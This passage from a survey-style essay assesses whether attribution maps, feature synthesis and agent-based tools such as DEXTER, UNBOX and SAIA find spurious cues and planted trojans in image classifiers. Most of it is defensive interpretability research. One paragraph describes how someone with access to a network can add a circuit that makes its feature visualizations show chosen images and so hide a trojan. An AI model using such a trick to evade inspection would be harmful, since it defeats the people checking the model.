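
$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no basis for flagging the planted one first. Casper and colleagues cite their paper when they warn that trojans are strongly learned and may be much easier to find than real bugs. Khaddaj and colleagues mostly assume this strength rather than measure it, although the detection algorithm they built on the assumption worked against a range of standard attacks. Nobody chooses an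 accidental cue for its strength, so it may well resemble the tag with a weight of 1. In that case, synthesis would do worse on such cues than it does on the benchmark.

The natural-feature trojans seem to contradict this, since people recognised them best even though they change the fewest predictions. The toy suggests that a cue can have a modest effect in photographs and still be easy to synthesise. A small fork in a photograph, say $t=1.4$, adds only 2 points to the score, which is often too little to beat the other classes, but synthesis can push $t$ to 6 and add 25 points.

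A rare spurious pattern with correct labels falls between the trojan and the common cue. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) used datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 training images and added a pattern to a handful of images from one class, leaving the labels correct. They counted how many test images gained more than 0.1 in the predicted probability of that class when the pattern was added. With their strongest random pattern, one to three training examples were enough to raise this count significantly on all three datasets. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed.

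They also describe a spurious correlation that nobody planted. A face-recognition training set contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the resulting network raised the probability of "Tony Blair" by 0.1 for anyone in front of pink. The engineer would almost never sample an image with a cue like this, so only synthesis has a chance of finding it. But the effect is far smaller than a trojan's, and synthesis may well produce the legitimate features of the class instead.

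| Cue | Example | Attribution maps | Feature synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the user's images, strong | Tag on every grade 2 knee | Can mark it | Can construct it |
| Common in the user's images, weak | The same tag with a weight of 1 | Can mark it, but faintly | Tends to return legitimate features |
| Rare or absent, strong | Smiley emoji trojan | Have nothing to mark | Can construct it |
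| Rare or absent, weak | Pink background | Have nothing to mark | Tends to return legitimate features |

The second and third rows are where the choice of tool matters most.

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown cue by comparing maps of cue-free images only (their CCM measure). This may be too harsh a test of attribution for an ordinary spurious correlation. If the engineer's X-rays come from the same source as the training data, every grade 2 knee has a tag, including the first one she opens. She may not recognise the tag as a problem, but her images do contain it, unlike the cue-free images used for CCM.

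The cue-free test is fair if her X-rays come from a hospital that uses no tags. But a network that used the tag to identify grade 2 should then be less accurate on grade 2, much as the pneumonia network did worse at a third hospital system. She will notice the drop if she has correct labels for her images. With a trojan, she gets no such warning, because the network works normally without the trigger.

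### What the person still has to do

A map shows *where* the network responds, and a synthesised image shows *what* it responds to. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses this distinction to explain why neither is enough alone. The engineer can easily recognise what lies under a bright patch in a map, because it is part of a real X-ray, but she has to decide whether the network should be using that region and which property of it matters. With a synthesised image, she first has to recognise what it shows. Once she sees a fork in an image synthesised for "cicada", it is obviously wrong for that class.

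The sampling formula can include her judgment. Suppose she treats a highlighted cue as suspicious with probability $q$. The chance that she catches it in $n$ maps is then

$$1-(1-pq)^n$$

For $p=0.2$ and $n=10$, a $q$ of 0.3 lowers the chance from 89% to 46%. Even 46% is optimistic, because the formula treats each map as an independent chance. Someone who has stopped noticing hospital tags will overlook them in all ten maps. Synthesis has a similar problem, because seeing ten pictures of the same unrecognisable pattern helps little more than seeing one.

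*Feature Accentuation* tries to show both where and what, by starting the synthesis from a real photograph $x_0$ instead of noise. Leaving out random crops and noise, the method looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \big(f_v(x) - \lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\rVert\big)$$

where $f_v$ is the response of interest and $f_\ell$ the activations in a chosen layer. The second term keeps the network's processing close to that of the original. For a barber shop that a network had classified as a truck, the method exaggerated the wrinkled curtain that the network had apparently taken for the truck's side.

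In one test, participants had to pick which of two similar images would strongly activate a feature. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with example images from the dataset and 58.4% with accentuated images. Guessing would give 50%, so the explanations helped only a little, though the task used unintuitive features and was meant to be hard.

The method is better at explaining a misclassified image than at finding a cue the image lacks. Its developers acknowledge that finding spurious features may require images far from the original, which the second term discourages. In the toy example, gradient ascent can't find the tag from any starting point below $t=1$, and a search from an untagged X-ray starts at $t=0$. The method can also raise false alarms. When its developers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, it added bus-like features that the network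 had not detected there, so they recommend using an attribution map as a mask.

### Cues without a location

Both families mostly fail to reveal blur and style, for different reasons. Suppose the tag's 10 points came instead from a property of the whole picture, such as its texture. In a picture of 224×224 pixels, integrated gradients would divide the 10 points among 50,176 pixels, about 0.0002 each. A 64×64 patch with the same effect would get about 0.0024 per pixel, 12 times as much. The texture therefore appears on the map as a faint, even signal that a viewer will take for background. A viewer who does notice it learns that the whole picture matters, but not which property of it.

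Most image priors favour smooth pictures, so many synthesised images look blurred whether or not the network relies on blur. An engineer who sees a blurry pug may therefore be unable to tell whether the model has learned to associate blurred backgrounds with pugs. Textures are a little easier to find, because a synthesised patch can show jellybeans or wood grain, but the viewer has to realise that the surface matters and the object doesn't. In their 2024 report, Casper and colleagues leave open whether style triggers are beyond current tools or too hard for ordinary survey participants to interpret.

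Networks seem to learn cues without a location at least as easily as cues with one. Yang and colleagues found that random patterns spread over the whole picture generally had a stronger effect than small patches in a corner.

### What an attribution can't guarantee

Two theoretical papers examine what can be inferred from these tools in the worst case. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that satisfy both completeness and *linearity*. If there are several baselines, the reference point for completeness is the model's average output over them. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

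The toy is a sum of this kind. If $h(t)$ is the tag's contribution and the baseline is zero, the two properties leave only one possible attribution $\Phi_t$ for the tag:

$$\Phi_t = h(t) - h(0)$$

The attribution is the difference between the curve's values at two points, so it doesn't show the curve's shape between or near them. For example, $h_1(t)=5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$ and $h_2(t)=10\min(t,1)$ both give the tag an attribution of 10 at $t=3$, but making the tag slightly fainter lowers the first score and leaves the second unchanged. With $h_3(t)=\min(t,\,3-t)$, the tag's attribution at $t=3$ is 0, even though small changes in the tag change the score.

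Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any local behaviour the user wants to distinguish. Say she wants to decide from the attribution whether a model responds to a feature. *Specificity* is her lowest probability, over all models that ignore the feature, of correctly saying so. *Sensitivity* is the corresponding figure for models that use it. For any rule she might follow,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

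and tossing a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline has some weight outside the range of variation in question. Second, for any behaviour inside that range, the class of possible models includes one that combines it with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside the range. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

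The first assumption matters a lot for the engineer because she wants to know what happens if the tag disappears, not if it gets slightly fainter. Under both $h_1$ and $h_2$, removing the tag lowers the score by 10, as the attribution indicates. The theorem no longer applies if the range of variation includes the baseline. In practice, however, an all-black picture is not the same as her X-ray without its tag, and the contributions of different pixels in a real network don't simply add up.

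The theorem is also about the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. On the images, all five methods they tried, including the plain gradient, did about as well as guessing at telling whether the output responded to a feature. But a "feature" in this test was a single pixel, which they varied by up to 10% of its range, so a method could fail the test and still highlight a whole tag.

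Their remedy is to query the model directly. If its output can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the feature, then $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ can detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with no false alarms and a sensitivity of

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

This has the same form as the sampling formula, because each query is another chance to hit a point where the effect appears. In one example, about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity above 90% for ten pixels of a watermark. Pasting a tag onto untagged X-rays is a similar query that takes less work, but with either method the engineer has to suspect the tag first.

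Later papers have tried to get around this result. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. They also prove that a feature is irrelevant if its SHAP value is zero on the "extended support", which includes every combination of the values that individual features take. In practice, the user shuffles each feature independently across the dataset before computing SHAP values. This works for tabular data, but shuffling each pixel of an X-ray independently would produce noise, and a network's behaviour on noise is of little interest.

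*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity, and builds a full model's attributions from those of very simple functions. The theorem requires both properties, so it doesn't apply to this method, but that doesn't show that the method finds tags.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable, and complete (ordering every pair). The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use correlated features differently. A tag on every grade 2 knee is strongly correlated with the real signs of grade 2, so two networks trained on the same X-rays may rely on the tag to different degrees. This is a reason not to apply an explanation of one network to another, but it is less of a problem for the engineer,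 who is asking about a single finished network.

### What a maximum can't guarantee

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a comparable result for feature visualization. They generously assume that the search succeeds completely, so the user knows which images produce the highest and lowest responses and what those responses are. She then has to predict the response $f(x)$ to another image. If she always guesses the midpoint between the two values, she is never wrong by more than half the range. The paper shows that no other rule has a better guarantee if she knows only that $f$ is a neural network, even one trained in the standard way. She can't even be sure whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Better guarantees require much stronger assumptions, for instance that $f$ is a straight-line function of a single input.

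Suppose we replace the tag term $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$ in the toy example with $50\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-5.5)$. The highest-scoring picture is still all tag, and its score is still 25. But if real tags never exceed $t=3$, they now have no effect on the score, and the engineer would worry about a flaw that never shows up in an X-ray.

However, she only needs a lead and doesn't have to predict the whole function. She can test that lead by pasting in a real tag. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use feature visualization to explore a model, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

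They also checked whether an ordinary network processes visualizations the way it processes photographs. In Inception-V1, an older image network, they compared the activations for a class's visualization with those for photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as photographs of unrelated classes, and they became more similar only in later layers. *Feature Accentuation* responds directly to this finding. In a version of the same check, the activations for its images were closer to those for natural images of the class than the natural images' activations were to each other. But this is because the method starts from a photograph and penalizes moving away from it, and these restrictions also make it hard to add a cue that the photograph lacks.

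Finally, Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can manipulate its feature visualizations. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualization in progress and responds differently to each. The visualizations then showed whatever they chose, such as the Mona Lisa, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An attacker who plants a trojan by altering the network could hide it this way. The engineer has less reason to worry about this if her network learned to rely on the tag by accident.

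## Do tools that generate images find spurious cues that nobody planted?

People have used synthesis tools to find many planted triggers, but these may be much easier to find than cues that a network picked up by accident. Nobody knows the accidental cues in advance, so a tool's suggestions have to be tested. If a tool suggests that a network uses fences to recognise llamas, someone has to add fences to pictures, or remove them, and see whether the output changes. Researchers have run such tests for some of the unplanted cues they report, but for others they rely on how the pictures look.

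### Cats, cartons and fences

In an appendix to their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE, which searches for real photographs that act like synthetic patches, on an ordinary ResNet-18. When they searched for pictures that would make the network label an envelope as a "carton", they found cats. Pictures of young children made it label a tandem bicycle as a "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to bias in the training data, which presumably includes photographs of cats in boxes and children on tricycles.

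Before SNAFUE returns any photographs, it tests the candidates by pasting them as patches into pictures of the source class. The researchers count how often the network then predicts the target class, and subtract how often it does so without the patch. They ran the search on 5,000 pairs of similar classes. Of the 50,000 photographs it returned, 6.9% worked on at least half of the source pictures, compared with 10.4% for patches cut from photographs of the target class itself. Success was much rarer with unrelated classes. When the researchers looked for patches that would make the network classify clothing as traffic objects such as fire engines, only one photograph in 1,000 worked that often.

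The test could be stricter. A patch covers 15% of the picture and may hide part of the envelope, but the success rate doesn't subtract the effect of a neutral patch of the same size. SNAFUE also chooses its final photographs by how well they work on 50 source pictures. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the success rates were probably measured on the same pictures used for the selection. The test also covers only ten particular photographs. A person decided that they have cats in common, and pasting in new photographs of cats would check that.

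The evidence that classifiers use fences as a cue is weaker. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) generated images from random noise by maximising Inception-V3's class scores. The images for "llama" and "zebra" contained patterns resembling the wire mesh and wooden slats of zoo fences, and those for "hammer", "nail" and "screw" contained shapes resembling fingers and hands. Carloni shows the llama image next to photographs of llamas behind fences, but describes no test that adds or removes a fence. He acknowledges that such images can't prove what a unit has learned and may only hint at a bias. Maximising a score brings out anything that raises it, so fences could have a large effect on how the model classifies real photographs or almost none.

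### Searching for words instead of pixels

The viewer of a class visualization has to describe a strange picture in words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the words directly and uses a diffusion model to generate pictures from them.

DEXTER starts from a sentence with blanks. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes the sentence, Stable Diffusion draws it, and the classifier scores the picture. All three networks stay fixed. The search adjusts only a short row of vectors $v$ in front of the sentence, which influences the words that BERT picks. If $w(v)$ is the completed sentence, $G$ the diffusion model and $f_c$ the classifier's probability for the target class, the search minimises

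$$-\log f_c\big(G(w(v))\big) \;-\; \sum_i \log q_i(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the word that has worked best on average in blank $i$ so far, and $q_i(y_i)$ is the probability BERT gives it. The second term keeps the search close to words that work. Without it, the signal passed back through the diffusion model was often too weak to learn from. To look for biases, a vision-language model captions 50 of the resulting pictures, and a language model uses the captions to report what the classifier seems to rely on. The method needs the classifier's weights but no photographs, and the search takes about ten minutes per class.

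Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER on 30 ImageNet classes from Salient ImageNet, a dataset that labels a network's most important features for each class as spurious or as "core", meaning relevant to the class. Half of the 30 classes were of each type. They made 100 pictures per class from each kind of prompt and counted how many activated the class:

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
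|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| ChatGPT's description of the class | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| DiffExplainer, an earlier method | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

We would expect this pattern if, for the spurious classes, the classifier needs something besides the object. The class name alone is nearly enough for the core classes, and DEXTER's extra words help mainly with the spurious ones. But the counts vary so much between classes that the gain of 20 points has a standard error of about 13, if we treat the two sets of counts as independent. The test also measures only how well the pictures activate the classifier, not whether DEXTER's words name the feature labeled as spurious in the dataset.

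A more direct example is "dog sled". The network's five most active features for this class are all spurious, and none includes a sled. For these features, DEXTER's pictures were a closer match than DiffExplainer's to the regions the network attends to. In a survey of 100 people who compared such pictures with heat maps, DEXTER did better on shared concepts, but DiffExplainer did better on shared shapes, textures and colours, plausibly because DEXTER searches in words.

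Carnemolla and colleagues also checked the language model's reports for hallucinations. They took the most prominent cue from each report, added it to the prompt, and found that the classifier's response rose. This is good evidence that the cue affects the classifier, but it doesn't show that the cue is spurious, because a legitimate feature would have the same effect.

In another test, the researchers planted a bias by training an age classifier on faces with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. People rated the reports on this classifier at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, but the researchers had told them about the bias beforehand, and reports on a classifier trained on balanced data scored 3.9. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether a report would reveal a bias to someone who didn't know of it.

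### The same search with output probabilities only

An engineer who can reach a classifier only through a web service has no gradients to follow. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, replace them with advice from language models. At step $t$, a diffusion model draws the prompt $p_t$, and the classifier returns the probability $s_t$ of the target class. The program computes

$$T_t = s_t - \bar s_{t-1}, \qquad I_t = \max(0,\ \tau - s_t)$$

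where $\bar s_{t-1}$ is a moving average of earlier scores and $\tau$ a threshold. $T_t$ shows whether the prompt is improving, and $I_t$ how far it still has to go. The program translates the two numbers into stock phrases, such as advice to keep going with small adjustments. One language model suggests an edit on this basis, and another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words. The program also draws the meaningful words of successful prompts one at a time and keeps the five words with the highest scores.

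The search starts from "a picture of a random object", so the user doesn't have to know what the class is. It takes up to 1,000 steps of 15 seconds each, or about four hours per class on two data-centre GPUs.

On the same 30 classes, the researchers measured how close the five words came in meaning to the class name. UNBOX scored 0.64 for a ResNet-50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer, against 0.47 and 0.34 for DEXTER. This is the wrong score for judging how well a tool finds spurious cues, because a tool that returned only "snow" and "husky" for "dog sled" would score badly despite having found some. Carnemolla and colleagues make the same point about their lower scores. They also compared the words with captions of training photographs, but captions list what is in a picture whether or not the classifier uses it.

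Waterbirds is a better test, because its makers pasted most land birds onto land backgrounds and most water birds onto water. Starting from "a picture of a bird", UNBOX returned "branch" and "water". The researchers used these words to sort the training images into groups, then retrained the classifier to improve accuracy on its worst group. That accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the true groups were known. The same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 90.0% on a hair-colour task with celebrity faces, where nobody had planted the link between blond hair and women.

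The words correctly describe the bias in the data, but it is less clear that they came from the classifier. A vision-language model described the successful pictures, and the program ranked the descriptions by frequency. An image generator that draws a water bird will probably add water anyway, so a classifier that ignores backgrounds might have produced the same list. Running the search on such a classifier would show whether it does.

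UNBOX also suggested several cues that nobody had planted. The ResNet-50 often predicted "snorkel" for pictures of water, waves or marine animals. The vision transformer predicted "space bar" for scenes of typing, whether or not the key was visible, and "library" for classrooms. The researchers inferred these cues from the generated pictures, the highest-scoring words and Grad-CAM maps. (The maps require the network's weights, so a user with only the probabilities couldn't make them.)

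These pictures are stronger evidence than the llama's fence. They look realistic, and if the classifier labels a picture of only waves as a snorkel, the waves were enough to produce that label in that picture. But the researchers don't describe testing the classifier on photographs of snorkels with the water removed. The tool also produced an image that contains the suspected cue, which attribution maps usually don't provide.

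### An agent that tests its own guesses

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA makes such tests part of the search. The user names a concept, such as "teddy bear". The agent can query the classifier, look up the highest-scoring pictures in a dataset, generate new pictures, and edit existing ones. It proposes cues, writes code to test them, and revises its list until it settles on one.

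In a second stage, a separate copy of the language model checks the conclusion by writing ten prompts for images of the object with the cue and ten for images without it. If the classifier's average scores for the two sets of images are too similar, the agent gets the results back and starts another round. In one run, the agent first concluded that a classifier gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. The new images scored highest when a child was interacting with the bear, so the agent changed its hypothesis. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

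To grade the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 types of dependency, including colours, materials, settings, and the age or sex of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with score $O(x)$ and a second network that checks for the cue. When the object is present, the output is in effect

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the cue is present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

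so a larger $\alpha$ means a stronger dependency. (The paper calls $\alpha$ the factor that multiplies the score, but that would make the dependency weaker as $\alpha$ grows.)

The main measure is how well the agent's description predicts which of 20 new pictures will score high and which low. SAIA's predictions improved over the rounds and ended up better than those of three other methods: MAIA, an earlier agent with the same tools but no self-check; the best of ten MAIA runs; and a method that described only the top-scoring pictures in a dataset. With $\alpha = 0.9$, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the truth than a competitor's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This lead is modest, particularly over the third method, which runs no experiments. The comparison includes neither attribution maps nor any of the nine synthesis methods from the 2023 survey.

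The benchmark also suits a language model because a short text defines most of the cues, which makes them easy to name. The agent's instructions give two examples of bias, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards at the beach, and the benchmark's 18 types include both white objects and beach settings.

Models with two cues were harder. When a model needed both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four cases out of five, and MAIA in none. When either cue was enough, SAIA found both in only one case out of five. It found neither in three of the five, which doesn't fit Li and colleagues' suggestion that the agent stops once it has found one cue. For the bench, it settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, which is wrong but plausible, since such benches are often wooden. The failures on either-cue models matter for the engineer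 because her network may well give a high score for either the tag or real signs of arthritis.

Li and colleagues then applied SAIA to two widely used models. One was CLIP, with its similarity to a phrase such as "a picture of a teacher" as the score. The other was YOLOv8, an object detector, which they tested on objects that matter for driving. To check the results, they also selected real photographs with and without each cue:

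| Concept and model | Suspected cue | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, CLIP | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist, CLIP | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Pedestrian, YOLOv8 | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| Biker, YOLOv8 | View from behind or at 45° | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

All the differences are in the expected direction. The difference for teachers is tiny in real photographs, and without a measure of spread we can't rule out chance. A classroom is also fair evidence that someone is a teacher, and Li and colleagues leave it to users to decide which dependencies are harmful. The crosswalk result is more worrying because the difference is large and people who cross elsewhere are pedestrians too. But people on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera or less hidden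 than other people in the street, which could explain the difference. Painting out the crosswalk in the same photographs would show whether the crosswalk itself matters.

### Changing one feature of the same picture

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, come close to that kind of edit, although only in generated pictures. Their tool, Detect, uses StyleGAN, a generator whose 9,088 internal channels each tend to control one visible property, such as the shape of the eyebrows or the lighting. The program generates a face and uses gradients to find the channels that most affect the classifier. It then changes one channel at a time. If $x'$ is the changed face and $F_t$ the classifier's raw score for the target, a channel counts as influential when the change lowers the classifier's confidence by more than 40%:

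$$|F_t(x') - F_t(x)| > 0.4\,|F_t(x)|$$

A vision-language model then compares the two faces and judges whether the feature that defines the task has changed. If it hasn't, the channel counts as spurious, even if nobody named the cue before the test.

The researchers compared two networks that detect eyeglasses, a fully finetuned ResNet-50 (99.7% accuracy) and SWAG, a vision transformer in which they trained only the final layers (99.2% accuracy). In the ResNet, 65% of the influential channels were relevant to glasses, compared with 41% in SWAG. The ResNet's spurious channels controlled features such as eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG's often controlled face width, lighting and exposure. This approach can find cues that have no location in the image, such as lighting, which attribution maps and patches mostly miss.

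The exact ratios are doubtful because, for SWAG, Chen and colleagues list 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels but only 60 channels in total, so at least 35 must count as both. This may happen because a channel's effect differs from face to face, or because StyleGAN doesn't separate features perfectly and a change to the eyebrows can also alter the shading near the glasses. Counting changed pictures instead of channels still shows a difference between the networks, with 79% relevant for the ResNet and 33% for SWAG.

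Chen and colleagues also ran their own version of SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, on the glasses task. It suggested nine groups, but the maps formed a mostly continuous cloud. Most maps highlighted the area around the glasses, so it was unclear whether the network was using the frames or the eyebrows. The researchers conclude that SpRAy does not reliably identify such cues.

This is a fair illustration of what a heat map can't show, but a weak comparison of the two tools. Nobody had planted a cue, so there was no right answer to score either tool against. SpRAy sorts heat maps by location, and both eyebrows and lighting are hard cases for it because eyebrows sit next to glasses and lighting covers the whole face. A tag in the corner of some pictures would have suited it better.

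### Which cues have researchers added or removed?

The unplanted cues differ in how directly researchers have tested them:

| Cue and output | Tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, "carton" | SNAFUE | Added to real photographs |
| Eyebrows or lighting, glasses | Detect | Changed in generated faces |
| Crosswalk, pedestrian | SAIA | Generated and real pictures with and without it |
| Classroom, "teacher" | SAIA | The same, with a very small difference in real photographs |
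| Water, "snorkel" | UNBOX | Inspection of generated pictures, words and maps |
| Fences, "llama" | Class visualization | Inspection of synthesised images and photographs |

Changing a cue in the same picture is the most convincing test, because everything else is meant to stay the same. If the picture is generated, though, researchers still have to show that the effect carries over to photographs. In SAIA's results, for example, the gap between pictures with and without the cue shrank from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and doubled from 0.21 to 0.42 for pedestrians.

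### What a generator or language model can hide

An image generator can hide a spurious cue by including it in every picture. Li and colleagues noticed that their generator almost always drew a man when they asked for a person wearing a tie. If a classifier recognises ties only on men, these pictures won't reveal the problem, because almost none of them show a woman wearing a tie. When the researchers changed the prompts to control the share of men, SAIA still found the dependency at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. SAIA also did worse on models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons on men. Li and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the language model's learned associations.

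Other cues are hard to put into words. UNBOX failed on "howler monkey", a class in which many training photographs show dense foliage with subtle textures. Changing the prompt barely changed the score, so the search had little to guide it. Casper and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked a captioning program and ChatGPT to summarise SNAFUE's photographs. The summaries were right for the cats and the children. For the red and orange cars that the network confused with fiddler crabs, the summaries mentioned the cars but missed part of what the pictures had in common. For the photographs with parallel stripes, ChatGPT found no common theme. Current models would probably do better than those 2023 ones, but it is still hard to prompt a generator for a texture that has no name.

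A language model can also suggest spurious cues that the engineer doesn't know about. Hospital tags are a well-known problem in the research literature, so a current model might propose one given only that the classifier reads X-rays. She could then test the proposal on her own X-rays without generating any images. This works only for cues that someone has already written about, or cues that resemble them.

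Generating readable X-rays is harder. Carloni trained networks on chest X-rays and found that their class visualizations were abstract and unreadable, even for a network that told male from female patients with 96% accuracy. Adding penalties that favoured symmetry, realistic noise and the brightness of an average X-ray generally didn't make the images clearer. He thinks X-rays look so alike that a network must rely on subtle differences, and that a viewer without medical training can't tell a sign of disease from a shortcut. Chen and colleagues also expect general vision-language models to be unreliable at judging relevance in medical images.

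Detect might still help the engineer if a radiologist did the judging. The engineer would need a StyleGAN trained on knee X-rays from many hospitals, including some that use tags. If one of the StyleGAN's channels made a tag appear or disappear, Detect could show that the grade changes with the tag before anyone had thought of tags.
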